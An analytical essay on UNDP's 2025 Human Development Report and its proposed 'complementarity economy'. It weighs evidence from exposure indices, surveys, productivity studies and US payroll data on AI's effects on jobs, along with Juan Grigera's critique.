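# The UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report on AI and work: the case for a "complementarity economy"

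## What the report is and what it means by a complementarity economy

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Report yearly since 1990. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the edition released on 6 May 2025, is about artificial intelligence (AI). Its main proposal about work is a "complementarity economy", in which governments use taxes, subsidies, training and workers' rights to push AI towards extending what people do at work rather than merely taking the work over.

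The Human Development Report Office, a unit within UNDP, writes the report. Its director, Pedro Conceição, was lead author in 2025. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the Stanford economist Michael Spence chaired the advisory board. Citations name UNDP as the author, but the Office has editorial independence, and it states at the front of the report that the findings and recommendations are not the official position of UNDP or of any member state on its Executive Board. The complementarity economy is therefore a research team's proposal, published by UNDP, that does not bind any government.

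The Office also compiles the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines a country's health, education and income into a score between 0 and 1. Countries fall into low, medium, high and very high groups, and the top group starts at 0.800. The overview of the 2025 edition, UNDP's *A matter of choice*, projected that the global HDI would rise in 2024 by the smallest amount in 35 years of records, less than a quarter of the average yearly gain. (The comparison leaves out the pandemic years, when the index fell.) The world had been on course to cross the 0.800 line by 2030. At the 2021–2024 pace, it would do so in 2033, and at the 2023–2024 pace, the date could slip by three decades. After shrinking for decades, the gap between the top and bottom groups had widened for four years in a row.

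Progress has not picked up since. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the Human Development Index for 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

This slowdown is linked to AI through jobs. Over the past two or three decades, poorer countries created work at scale mainly by building factories and exporting what they made. UNDP describes a "triple squeeze" on that route: outside finance is scarce, factories offer fewer jobs, and trade tensions limit export options. Automation is part of the reason factories offer fewer jobs. A firm in a rich country that automates has less reason to look for cheap labour abroad. A firm in a poor country that wants to supply global manufacturers has to buy much the same labour-saving machinery to stay competitive, so its factories hire few people. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this jobless industrialization. If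 AI extends the pattern, poorer countries will lose more of the old route to jobs, and the Office wants to know what would make AI open a new one.

Part of the slowdown is in life expectancy, which policies on work can improve only indirectly. Life expectancy rose by about 0.13 of a year annually in 2023–2024, half its pace between 1990 and 2019.

On the web page for UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Conceição's team dismisses as futile any attempt to predict what AI will do to employment, and asks instead which choices would make the technology work for people. The complementarity economy is therefore a goal. Job losses in one country or another would not refute it, though they might count against the underlying belief that societies can steer AI at all.

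### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Economists who study automation usually start with the task, a single piece of work such as reading a scan or answering a call. A job is a bundle of tasks. The International Standard Classification of Occupations lists more than a dozen tasks for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, and a US occupational database lists 30. Software that classifies images takes on one part of the job, but the radiologist still consults with patients and colleagues. Bonney and colleagues (2024), whom UNDP cites, found that about 27% of US firms using AI reported effects on tasks, while only 5% reported any change in employment.

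Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically affect the tasks in a job. Even in a highly exposed job, it may be that nobody uses AI or that using it would not be profitable. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), whom the report also cites, judged that computer vision (software that interprets images) could automate 36% of US private-sector jobs, but they found a business case for automating only 8%.

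Automation means that AI does work people did before. In chapter 6, UNDP uses "augmentation" for AI that both raises workers' productivity and creates new kinds of roles for them, but either effect can occur without the other. A translator who gets through twice as many pages with AI is more productive but has no new role, while a hospital that hires someone to check an AI system's recommendations has created a role, whether or not its doctors work any faster. UNDP's own opinion survey asks about the two effects separately and uses "augmentation" only for new roles.

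Two further terms, displacement and reinstatement, come from the economists Daron Acemoğlu and Pascual Restrepo, who built a formal model of machines taking over tasks. Displacement is the loss of tasks to machines, and reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people. For roughly the first 40 years of the computer age, the two happened at about the same rate in the high-income countries that digitised fastest. Since the late 1980s, displacement has outpaced reinstatement in some of those countries, including the United States.

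### The definition

In chapter 6, UNDP defines a complementarity economy as one where automation and augmentation happen in parallel, and policymakers try to "tilt the balance towards augmentation" while supporting people through the disruption. UNDP expects that AI will amplify work people already do, more people will enter the labour market, and new industries and jobs will appear.

The definition of a "complementarity economy" sets no ratio of new tasks to lost ones, and no level of employment or wages, at which an economy would qualify. The term describes a direction of change, so a government could claim to be moving in that direction on quite weak evidence.

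It also covers more than the choice between replacing and assisting workers. The Office wants institutions that let workers use AI on their own terms and that limit how far AI restricts their agency, including through workplace surveillance and software that sets the pace of work. It also wants fair pay and decent conditions for the people who label data for AI companies, often in low- and middle-income countries. These aims are reasonable, but an employer can meet some without meeting others. A warehouse could keep every worker and raise output per head while still tracking each of them by the second. This would count as augmentation if the term only meant assisting workers instead of replacing them, but it would not meet the Office's wider aims.

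The complementarity economy is one of three areas of action in the report. Under another, "driving innovation with intent", the Office proposes steering AI research towards socially valuable uses, partly by adding benchmarks that measure what a system contributes to human development. Under the third, "investing in capabilities that count", it proposes putting money into education and health care, and using AI to improve both.

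The complementarity economy is easy to confuse with three related ideas. One is a ban on automation, which UNDP does not propose. It expects automation to continue, calls for social protection for people who lose out from it, and is wary even of a tax on robots.

A complementarity economy also differs from having a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews or approves what a system produces before it takes effect. The first concerns a whole labour market, and the second is a feature of a single system. The Office wants human review where the stakes are high, and counts it among the new work that AI brings. But a bank that dismissed forty loan officers and kept two to approve its software's decisions would still have a human in the loop.

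"So-so technology" is Acemoğlu's term for automation that removes jobs while adding little productivity. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $20 an hour and software does the same work for $19. If the firm switches, it saves $1 an hour, while the clerk loses $20 an hour in wages. Prices hardly fall, so the firm gains few new customers and has no reason to hire. If the software cost $2 instead, the clerk would still lose the job, but the saving would be large enough to lower prices or pay for expansion, which might create some jobs at this firm or elsewhere.

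A complementarity economy has to avoid the $19 software, but that does not settle what to do about the $2 software, which is also automation and may be well worth having. The Office is a little imprecise when it describes so-so technology as AI that merely mimics what people do, because this suggests that imitation is the fault. In the example, the software imitates the clerk equally well at either price, and the $19 version is so-so because the gain is small.

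### Where the idea comes from

Little of this is original to UNDP, as the report's notes show. UNDP relies on Acemoğlu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson for the claim that technology has no fixed direction. They argue that technical progress often hurt the workers it first affected, and that workers shared in the gains only after institutions, sometimes new ones, had changed the incentives. David Autor, also at MIT, is a source for the older division of work into routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out in advance as steps, and nonroutine ones. UNDP cites his more recent writing for the hope that AI could make the labour market more inclusive, and his work with colleagues on new occupations for the hope that new kinds of jobs will follow. It relies on Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford for the idea of AI that augments and extends human labour.

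These economists write largely about the United States and other rich countries. With help from Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz, the Office applies their argument to places where many people work for themselves, expertise is scarce, and manufacturing is becoming less viable as a path to development. This is probably the most distinctive part of the report's treatment of work. But the argument fits these places less well, because a policy that changes how employers use AI has less effect where there are few large employers.

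### A call centre with 100 agents

How much protection does augmentation give a worker? Another invented example helps. A call centre employs 100 agents. It gives them an AI assistant that suggests answers, and each agent can now handle 15% more calls. Nobody's job has gone to a machine, and every agent is more productive, which satisfies half of UNDP's definition of augmentation. (The 15% is made up, though Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) did measure gains among real call-centre agents.)

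The number of agents the centre needs is the volume of calls divided by the calls each agent can take. Count the old volume as 100 and the old rate as 1. If the calls stay the same, the centre needs 100 ÷ 1.15, or about 87 agents. If calls rise by 20%, it needs 120 ÷ 1.15, or about 104. In general, with demand growing by a share *d* and output per agent by a share *g*:

agents needed = 100 × (1 + *d*) ÷ (1 + *g*)

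Augmenting workers does not by itself protect employment, which holds steady only if demand grows as fast as productivity, here by 15%. The same tool, used in the same way by the same people, leads to a loss of 13 jobs in one case and a gain of four in the other.

The tool seems unlikely to create the extra demand on its own by making calls cheaper. Labour per call falls by 13%. If wages make up 60% of the centre's costs and the centre passes the whole saving on to its clients, its price drops by about 8%. Clients would have to respond to that cut by buying 15% more calls. Customers might respond that strongly for some services, but few people would call their bank more often because answering calls costs the bank less.

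There are other ways to keep the 13 jobs. The centre might need people to check the assistant's suggestions and keep its information up to date. Thirteen such posts would restore the old headcount, and their work would consist of new tasks in Acemoğlu and Restrepo's sense. Or the manager might keep all 100 agents and let them spend longer with each caller. This is the kind of choice the Office has in mind, but the centre would give up a saving that a competitor might take.

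In chapter 1, well before it fully defines the complementarity economy, UNDP acknowledges that AI's net effect on employment depends on how automation and augmentation balance out in the short term, what new tasks appear over a longer period, and how demand develops for goods and services that have become cheaper to produce. It adds that automation tends to reduce jobs and wages for existing workers even when the economy as a whole gains.

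In the historical cases in the report's notes, new technology increased demand for workers in some occupations and reduced it in others. Jet engines made pilots far more productive and air travel much cheaper, so people flew much more and demand for pilots boomed. Cash machines took over part of the bank teller's work, so each branch needed fewer tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. By contrast, the number of people working as typists and word processors in the United States fell from about a million in 1980 to about 33,000 now. Word-processing software made typists faster, but it also let everyone else do their own typing.

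A government can't use the definition of a complementarity economy to predict whether AI will complement its call-centre agents, as automation did pilots, or replace them, as it did typists. The Office says the factors that determine this are uncertain but still result from "deliberate policy, firm and individual choices". That is easier to accept for new tasks, which a firm can design and a ministry can subsidise, than for demand. A government can pay for more nursing or teaching, but it can do little to make people phone their insurers more often.

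## Why the report expects AI to complement workers, and the objections

UNDP believes governments can tilt AI towards augmentation partly because, in its view, AI lends itself to augmentation more than earlier software did. It makes this case mostly in chapter 1 of *A matter of choice*. Four claims carry it:

1. Earlier software automated routine work, and institutions as well as technology shaped how workers fared.
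2. A job is more than the tasks a machine can do, so AI can take over some of them without replacing the worker.
3. AI gives people new things to do, because it spreads expertise, produces output that someone has to check, and tailors services to individuals.
4. The direction AI takes is a matter of choice.

Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, disputes parts of the report's argument in a 2026 paper for the journal *Development and Change*. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his critique. He credits UNDP with rejecting the idea that technology changes the world regardless of what people want, but doubts that most people have much say.

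### How earlier software changed work

UNDP calls earlier software "classical programming". A person writes explicit rules, and the machine follows them the same way every time. This suits routine tasks such as running a payroll. The cost of computing fell about a trillionfold between the mid-20th century and the late 2000s, so firms had a strong incentive to automate every routine task they could.

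Software also created a lot of work. India alone has more than 5 million software developers. According to figures UNDP cites, 60% of US employment in 2020 was in occupations that had not existed 80 years earlier. New tasks related to technology accounted for more than 85% of employment growth over that period.

The 60% figure shows only where people worked in 2020, not what happened to those whose occupations shrank. Because it covers 80 years, it can also hide poor results in the most recent decades, such as those in the rich countries where displacement has outpaced reinstatement since the late 1980s. The new work tended to require advanced expertise and rarely appeared in the places that had lost the old work. Factory and office workers, in the middle of the wage range, lost ground to people at both ends.

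UNDP gives institutions and policies, as well as technology, a crucial role in how AI affects workers. The timing of changes in US wages offers some support for this. Acemoğlu and Johnson wrote *Power and Progress*, and one of them describes on the website of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) how US real wages grew together for almost all demographic groups from the 1940s to the 1970s, then diverged from about 1980. Firms used computers before and after 1980, so their existence alone can't explain the change. But computers also became far cheaper, which might explain some of the divergence without any change in institutions.

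However, UNDP also found that in most countries, occupations with many nonroutine tasks have gained more employment since 2006 than routine ones, whatever the country's income level or economic structure. If countries with very different labour laws went through the same shift, technology was probably the main cause. Institutions may still explain how quickly it happened, which workers it hurt, and why displacement exceeded reinstatement in some countries and not others.

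Poorer countries had even less control. Global competition drives the jobless industrialization that Rodrik describes, and a labour ministry can do little about it. UNDP hopes AI will help these countries create jobs in services instead. It suggests that AI lowers language barriers to trade, and that more people will buy services as they become cheaper.

VoxDev, a website on development economics, raises the worry that AI will close this route as well. India grew by selling software and back-office work abroad, and many countries hoped to follow, but AI threatens the simpler services they might have sold first, such as copyediting, logo design and basic coding. UNDP's best counterexample is road freight in Brazil, where about two-thirds of the million drivers are self-employed. Locally built platforms now handle more than half of the country's road freight, matching drivers with loads and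 improving their routes. But chatbots can edit copy and can't drive lorries, so the hope seems better founded for local services than for those that poorer countries sell over the internet.

### Why there are still radiologists

According to a 2016 forecast, AI would eliminate radiologists within about a decade, but by 2025 there was a global shortage of them. UNDP gives three reasons AI did not replace them. First, AI could classify images but was useless for several other parts of the job, including dealing with people. Second, it created new tasks, because someone had to interpret its recommendations. Third, radiologists became more effective because they could spend the time AI saved them on the rest of their work.

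UNDP sees the same pattern in the US census of 1890. Clerks took eight years to process the 1880 returns by hand, for a population of about 50 million. With a tabulating machine, they took two years to process the 1890 returns, for 63 million. They still had to summarise the data and write the reports, and they now also had to transfer data from the forms to punch cards. But UNDP gives no headcount for either census, so the example shows that the work changed, but not whether the number of clerks rose or fell.

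According to King's Global Affairs, Grigera attributes the continued demand for radiologists to training caps and staff shortages, not to work created by AI. This makes radiology weaker evidence that AI augments workers. If medical schools and hospitals train too few radiologists, those who qualify will find jobs whether or not AI helps them.

Even allowing for the shortage of radiologists, the 2016 forecast that AI would replace them looks wrong. A hospital that can't fill its radiology posts has a strong reason to let software do the whole job. Hospitals kept looking for radiologists, which suggests that the software couldn't do the whole job or that regulators and patients wouldn't allow it. The radiologist case therefore supports the claim that a job is more than its automatable tasks, but it is weak evidence that AI creates jobs.

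Grigera also notes that radiologists report some of the highest burnout in medicine, and that one study found more burnout among those who use AI. This may be because the busiest departments buy AI first, but the finding fits poorly with UNDP's description of radiologists as having time to spare.

### Sorting tasks by what could go wrong

UNDP generalises from such cases in a chart whose axes are the stakes of a task and the range of potential implications. The range is wide if a small change in the AI's output could lead to anything from a very good result to a catastrophe. AI can automate tasks with low stakes and a narrow range. When the stakes are high and the range is wide, a person has to evaluate the output, and UNDP expects AI and people to complement each other.

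Software that suggests captions for holiday photos would belong in the first group. UNDP's example of the second is software that searches social media for signs of suicidal intent. In the research UNDP cites, AI could not tell a joke about suicide from a genuine threat. It could still narrow millions of posts down to a number that people can read.

The chart supplements the older division between routine and nonroutine tasks, which treated nonroutine work as safe from automation. AI can do many nonroutine tasks, so UNDP also considers the consequences of a mistake when judging which work is protected.

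In chapter 5, UNDP calls the stakes high when a few people have power over many, or when a decision affects someone's property, freedom or life, or many parts of a life at once. It leaves the final judgement about stakes to individuals and societies, and says no advance in AI will remove the need for that judgement. In practice, the organisation that deploys the AI often decides first whether the stakes are high. Refusing one loan matters little to a bank but can ruin the applicant, so the bank may well automate the decision unless a law or its customers make it treat the decision as high-stakes.

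### What AI can do now

Some of the limits of AI that the UNDP described in 2025 have not lasted. It warned that passing a test is very different from applying medical knowledge in a clinic, and cited studies in which language models made mistakes when assigning codes to diagnoses and confidently answered multiple-choice questions that had no correct option.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that came closer to clinical work than an exam does. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system, which simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests step by step. *“Better than doctors”: Microsoft unveils diagnostic tool MAI-DxO* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, says the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors were right on 36% with textbooks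 and web searches, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the 304 in the study, so the doctors were at a disadvantage. The study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, AI can now work through a difficult case by asking questions and choosing tests, which is a large part of what UNDP meant by applying medical knowledge. The simulation did not test whether AI can examine a frightened patient who gives an incomplete history.

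UNDP argued that code is only the visible product of a long social process of conversations, negotiations and user testing, which it called "far beyond the reach of AI". Coding agents now plan a change, write it, test it and correct their own mistakes, and they often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Microsoft AI builds an agentic coding model into tools that programmers already use. Someone still has to decide what the software is for. If marketing wants to collect more customer data and the lawyers want to collect less, an agent can draft a compromise, but it can't make either side accept it. UNDP was right that settling such disputes is part of the job, but a firm may need far fewer people for that than it needed to write the code.

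UNDP's other reasons don't depend on what AI can do, so they would still apply if it scored higher on diagnostic tests. One is that people want someone to answer for decisions that affect their lives, and nobody can strike an AI system off the medical register or send it to prison. Another is that patients may be reluctant to take medical advice from a machine, and people give less weight to information they believe is fully automated. UNDP accepts that attitudes may change as people get used to AI.

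The philosopher Johannes Jaeger goes further in an essay that UNDP printed with the chapter. He argues that algorithms can't frame problems for themselves because nothing matters to them. In his view, things matter to a living being because it has to work constantly to keep existing, and algorithms are not alive. Better performance would not refute this either. But the argument offers workers little protection, because an employer can use software to process invoices even if nothing matters to the software.

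Requiring a human to take responsibility for decisions may protect few jobs, because one person can sign off a great many of them. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses a September 2026 report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human reviewer is not enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view, and Crick adds that they also need time and the authority to act on that view. The time allowed for each review would make a large difference to staffing. An office that makes 480 decisions a day would need one person working eight hours if each review took one minute, but ten people if each took ten minutes.

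The Microsoft results complicate the case for having doctors review AI diagnoses, because a doctor who is right less often than the system may overrule it when it is correct. This need not happen often, since checking a diagnosis is easier than making one. Where it does, human review would have to be justified more by accountability and patients' wishes than by catching errors.

### How AI is supposed to augment people

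UNDP describes three main ways AI can augment workers. The first is making advanced expertise easier to get. Expertise is scarce because it takes years of training and practice, and AI could let people with less training do some of what experts do. In one survey of AI startups, only 10% of products required users to be experts in coding or data. UNDP expects that a larger supply of capable people could reduce the extra pay that experts command, which would narrow wage gaps at the experts' expense.

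Grigera objects that a lack of expertise is often not the problem. UNDP suggests AI could bring cancer screening to low-income countries, but many clinics there lack scanners, maintenance and staff who can take a usable image. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) presents a hopeful view of AI in developing countries, but it too warns that countries cannot just import the tools and have to adapt them to local languages and institutions.

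AI could also complement workers through personalisation, because it can quickly fit lessons to pupils and advice to patients, for many people at once. If this makes teaching and health care much better, people may want more of both, which could raise demand for teachers and health workers. The demand condition from the call-centre example looks easiest to meet here, since most countries have less teaching and care than people want. However, someone has to pay for the extra teaching and care, and the data used for personalisation would also make it easier to profile and exploit people.

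The remaining route is the need to evaluate what AI produces. UNDP expects three new roles to arise from this need and from the work of adapting AI and keeping up with it. An explainer interprets AI output before anyone acts on it. A trainer gets better results from the AI by writing good instructions, connecting it to reliable documents or adapting a model to a particular field. A sustainer keeps skills and procedures up to date as AI changes. In a hospital, an explainer might tell a surgeon how far to trust a risk score, a trainer might connect the system to the hospital's own guidelines, and a sustainer might retrain the nurses when a new version arrives.

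UNDP doesn't estimate how many such jobs there will be, and its own account of computing gives a reason to doubt there will be many. It borrows a "ladder of generality" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which each generation of machines does more kinds of tasks with less human effort. If AI continues this trend, it won't need such careful instruction, and there will be less work for trainers. Explainers' jobs are probably safer, because their work depends partly on who is responsible for a decision.

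Even when the jobs exist, they may be worse than the ones they replace. In the summary by King's Global Affairs, Grigera distinguishes augmentation that widens a worker's discretion from augmentation that narrows it. An architect who tests designs with generative software has more choices, while a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones has fewer. Yet the council may well send more letters, and UNDP could count the approval work as a new role.

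This matters for pay as well as job satisfaction. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people keep their bargaining power when AI lets them do things they could not do before, because employers still need them to create value. An officer who only approves drafts has less of this power, since the council could train a replacement quickly. UNDP wants workers to use AI on their own terms and warns against using it as a crutch. But the need for human evaluation won't bring this about by itself, because an employer can meet it with very narrow jobs.

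### Whose choice is it?

Conceição, the Office's director, puts the last claim most strongly in *Envisioning the human development opportunity of AI*, writing that policy choices, not the technical properties of AI, will determine whether it is deployed in workers' favour. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 1, where UNDP bases much of its optimism on those properties. If AI's properties help workers when they favour augmentation, they can also do harm when they favour automation.

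Grigera's main objection is that UNDP uses the word "we" as if humanity made its decisions about AI together, when a worker dismissed by an algorithm had no part in them. He also found that AI is the grammatical subject of a sentence about twice a page, with verbs such as "surges" or "reshapes". He says the report mentions the companies that build and finance AI only in passing, if at all.

UNDP's own figures show that AI has few suppliers. In 2023, Nvidia took 92% of the revenue from data-centre graphics processors (the chips most AI runs on). In early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67% of the cloud computing market. Grigera adds that the United States and China account for 88% of relevant foundation models, the large models that other products run on, and that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014.

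In chapter 5, UNDP directly addresses who has power, so it is unfair to say the report makes only "passing mentions" of it. The chapter describes algorithms as choices that companies have written into code, and says most people can only accept or refuse them. It names the dominant suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, and warns that concentration could turn innovation away from what society needs. It also notes that dozens of laboratories compete to build the leading models, some of which are open for others to adapt.

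But most of that chapter's analysis of power concerns social media feeds, search and political persuasion. To narrow the gap between countries, UNDP proposes shared computing facilities, pooled expertise and talks on regulation under the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. These might help a government that wants its own AI industry, but they would do little for the council officer.

In Chapter 1, UNDP accepts that firms seeking to raise revenue and cut costs will play a central part in how AI is deployed. It cites a survey in which about a quarter of US firms using AI did so partly to replace workers' tasks, while two-thirds were not trying to replace tasks. It also notes that some workers decide for themselves whether to use AI. In the 2023/24 school year, 40% of US teachers used it, although only 18% of school districts gave any guidance.

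Concentrated ownership is therefore only part of the answer to Grigera's question. A hospital, not Nvidia, decides whether to keep its radiologists, and thousands of other employers make similar decisions with products from the same few suppliers. The suppliers influence which products are available and their prices, which matters a good deal if they mostly sell tools for cutting staff.

Competition may limit employers' choices more than the suppliers do. The call-centre manager can choose to keep all 100 agents while rivals cut theirs, but few managers could do so for long. A law that applied to every call centre would remove the disadvantage of keeping staff, at least among firms in the same country. This supports UNDP's emphasis on policy, but it also means goodwill from individual firms won't be enough.

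UNDP has since moved closer to Grigera's question. Its *Where the AI arc bends* describes an "AI Equity Gap" that depends partly on whose needs come first and whose voices can influence outcomes. In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, Grigera accepts that firms use AI to control workers more tightly, but disputes the assumption that this destroys workers' ability to resist. His practical worry is that governments and development banks that adopt the hopeful language of choice may end up financing the companies that leave everyone else with fewer options.

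## What the evidence shows on exposure, productivity and jobs

In chapter 6, UNDP supports its hopes for augmentation with estimates of which jobs AI could affect, a survey of what people expect, and research on productivity. It had much less evidence on employment itself. Most of that evidence has appeared since May 2025, and it looks worse for young workers than for everyone else.

### Exposure

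To estimate how many jobs AI could affect, UNDP used a method that Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond published in 2023 at the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). They took the tasks in the international list of occupations and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to score from 0 to 1 how much of each task such a model could do. They then looked at the average score for each occupation and how widely its task scores varied.

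Suppose a payroll clerk has five tasks, which score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.72 and the scores are close together, so the job counts as exposed to automation. A hotel manager's tasks score 0.9 for answering letters, but 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the rest. The average is 0.3 and the scores vary a lot, so the job counts as exposed to augmentation. Jobs that fall in between belong to what the ILO team called "the big unknown", because they could go either way. (The scores here are invented.)

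UNDP applied the method to ILO employment data and found more jobs exposed to augmentation than to automation in every HDI group. But in every group, the largest share of exposed jobs fell into the "big unknown" category.

The comparison supports a complementarity economy less than it appears to. "Augmentation" here means only that AI can do a small part of the job, whereas chapter 6 defines it as the worker becoming more productive or getting a new role. The scores also depend on what a 2023 model could do. If AI becomes able to set the hotel's prices and plan its staffing, two of the manager's scores might rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The average would then be 0.54, and the job would move into the "big unknown" category without anyone having chosen this.

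The ILO revised its index in 2025. *ILO Working Paper*, a summary by the European University Institute, says the new version relies more on surveys of people. Several AI tools then extend the survey answers to other tasks and act as "impartial arbiters" where experts and people in the occupation disagree. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) reports the main result, which is that generative AI could affect the jobs of about a quarter of the world's workers to some degree. The ILO thinks these jobs are more likely to change than to disappear. Its view is a judgement about which tasks would be left for people, and employers might still hire fewer people to do them.

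Exposure also doesn't measure cost, which explains why Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of US jobs are exposed to computer vision but automation would save more than it costs in just 8%. In one of their examples, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year, which is less than the system would cost to build and maintain.

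The gap between 36% and 8% is probably smaller for language models, because an office can rent a general chatbot for a monthly fee, while the bakery would need a system trained for its own ingredients. The 8% figure still shows why exposure shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it is a poor guide to how much office work firms will automate.

### What people expect

UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 61% expected augmentation and 51% expected automation. Expectations of both were lowest in the richest countries:

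| HDI group | Automation | Augmentation | Higher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 56.9% | 63.8% | 69.5% |
| High | 57.5% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Very high | 40.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |

These figures are not simply the share of people who said yes. UNDP added up everyone who answered "likely" or "very likely", plus half of those who answered "neutral". If every respondent had been neutral, the reported figure would have been 50%. Assuming that everyone answered, the rule amounts to this:

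reported share = 50% + ½ × (share answering likely − share answering unlikely)

The 51% for automation therefore means that people who thought it likely outnumbered those who thought it unlikely by only two percentage points. For augmentation, the lead was 22 points. In very high HDI countries, people who thought automation unlikely outnumbered those who thought it likely by 20 points.

The survey's wording also affects what the answers show. "Automation" meant that the respondent's job would be "significantly changed or replaced by AI". An accountant who expected AI to make the job more interesting would have counted as expecting automation, yet UNDP writes that 57% of people in low and medium HDI countries expect AI to replace their jobs. "Augmentation" meant that AI would help the respondent find job roles that don't yet exist, which someone might expect to do only after losing their current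 job.

About four in ten respondents expected both automation and augmentation. Only about 11% to 15% in each occupation group expected automation without augmentation, which may help a government that wants support for retraining. The survey is weak evidence of what AI will do to respondents' jobs, since most of them can't know what their employers will buy.

### From a call centre to the whole economy

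Experiments provide much firmer evidence on productivity. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents with and without it over the same months. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and also gave better answers. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell slightly. The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, so it could pass on what good agents did to those who had not yet worked it out. This is an example of AI spreading expertise, which is one of UNDP's main hopes.

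The study doesn't show that the agents' jobs were safe. It measured what each agent produced, not how many agents companies would employ once they all had such a tool. The productivity gain happens to match the one in the hypothetical call centre, which needed 13 fewer agents unless demand grew.

Gains of this size are common in experiments. A research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) puts them at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces. Ordinary use seems to produce much less. In surveys reported in the ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), workers say they save a few per cent of their hours. The ILO considers the gains real, but uneven and often unverified. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), values current time savings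 at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. Saved time adds to output only if workers use it productively, so this figure is closer to an upper limit on the immediate gain than to a measure of growth.

Why would a 15% gain in a workplace be so hard to find in national figures? Part of the answer is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which UNDP explains briefly in a box. For a small improvement in a well-functioning economy:

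rise in national output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × rise in the industry's productivity

If an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP and its productivity rises by 10%, national output rises by 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.5%.

Productivity here means the industry's output relative to all its inputs, including equipment and buildings. The call-centre study measured a 15% gain in output per hour of labour, which overstates the gain in this broader sense. In the invented call centre, where wages were 60% of costs, a 15% gain cut the cost of each call by about 8%. If call centres had sales equal to 1% of GDP, giving every agent the assistant would raise national output by roughly 0.08%.

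AI could still have a large effect by raising productivity in many industries at once. A 5% gain across industries whose sales equal 40% of GDP would add about 2% to output. But the theorem leaves out new products and faster invention, where UNDP thinks the largest gains may lie. It also doesn't measure how the extra output would be shared, and national income could rise by 2% while call-centre agents lost their jobs.

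UNDP's most striking numbers on invention come from materials science, where it reports that researchers using AI discovered 44% more materials than the earlier trend, with 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. It offers no second study to support these figures, so they are best left out of the argument unless someone can reproduce them.

### Jobs in the United States since 2022

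The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records to follow firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. AI has not caused widespread job losses.

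Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly adjusted.

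Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Anthropic's model Claude for the tasks in each occupation. Employment fell for young workers in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model. In occupations where users mostly work alongside it, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is probably the best evidence so far for UNDP's view that the difference between automation and augmentation matters for employment.

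It also complicates the hope that AI will help people with less training. In the call-centre study, beginners gained the most from AI, yet firms have stopped hiring beginners. One reason may be that a firm needs fewer new agents when they quickly reach the standard of experienced ones. Another, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, is that AI replaces the written-down knowledge people get from formal education but complements what they learn on the job.

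The payroll figures don't prove that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that they do. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, and is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients. A rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. McKinsey cites an estimate by New York Fed economists that it accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. But the payroll gap remains after controls for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. And if AI does replace what people learn at university, controlling for education would hide part of its effect.

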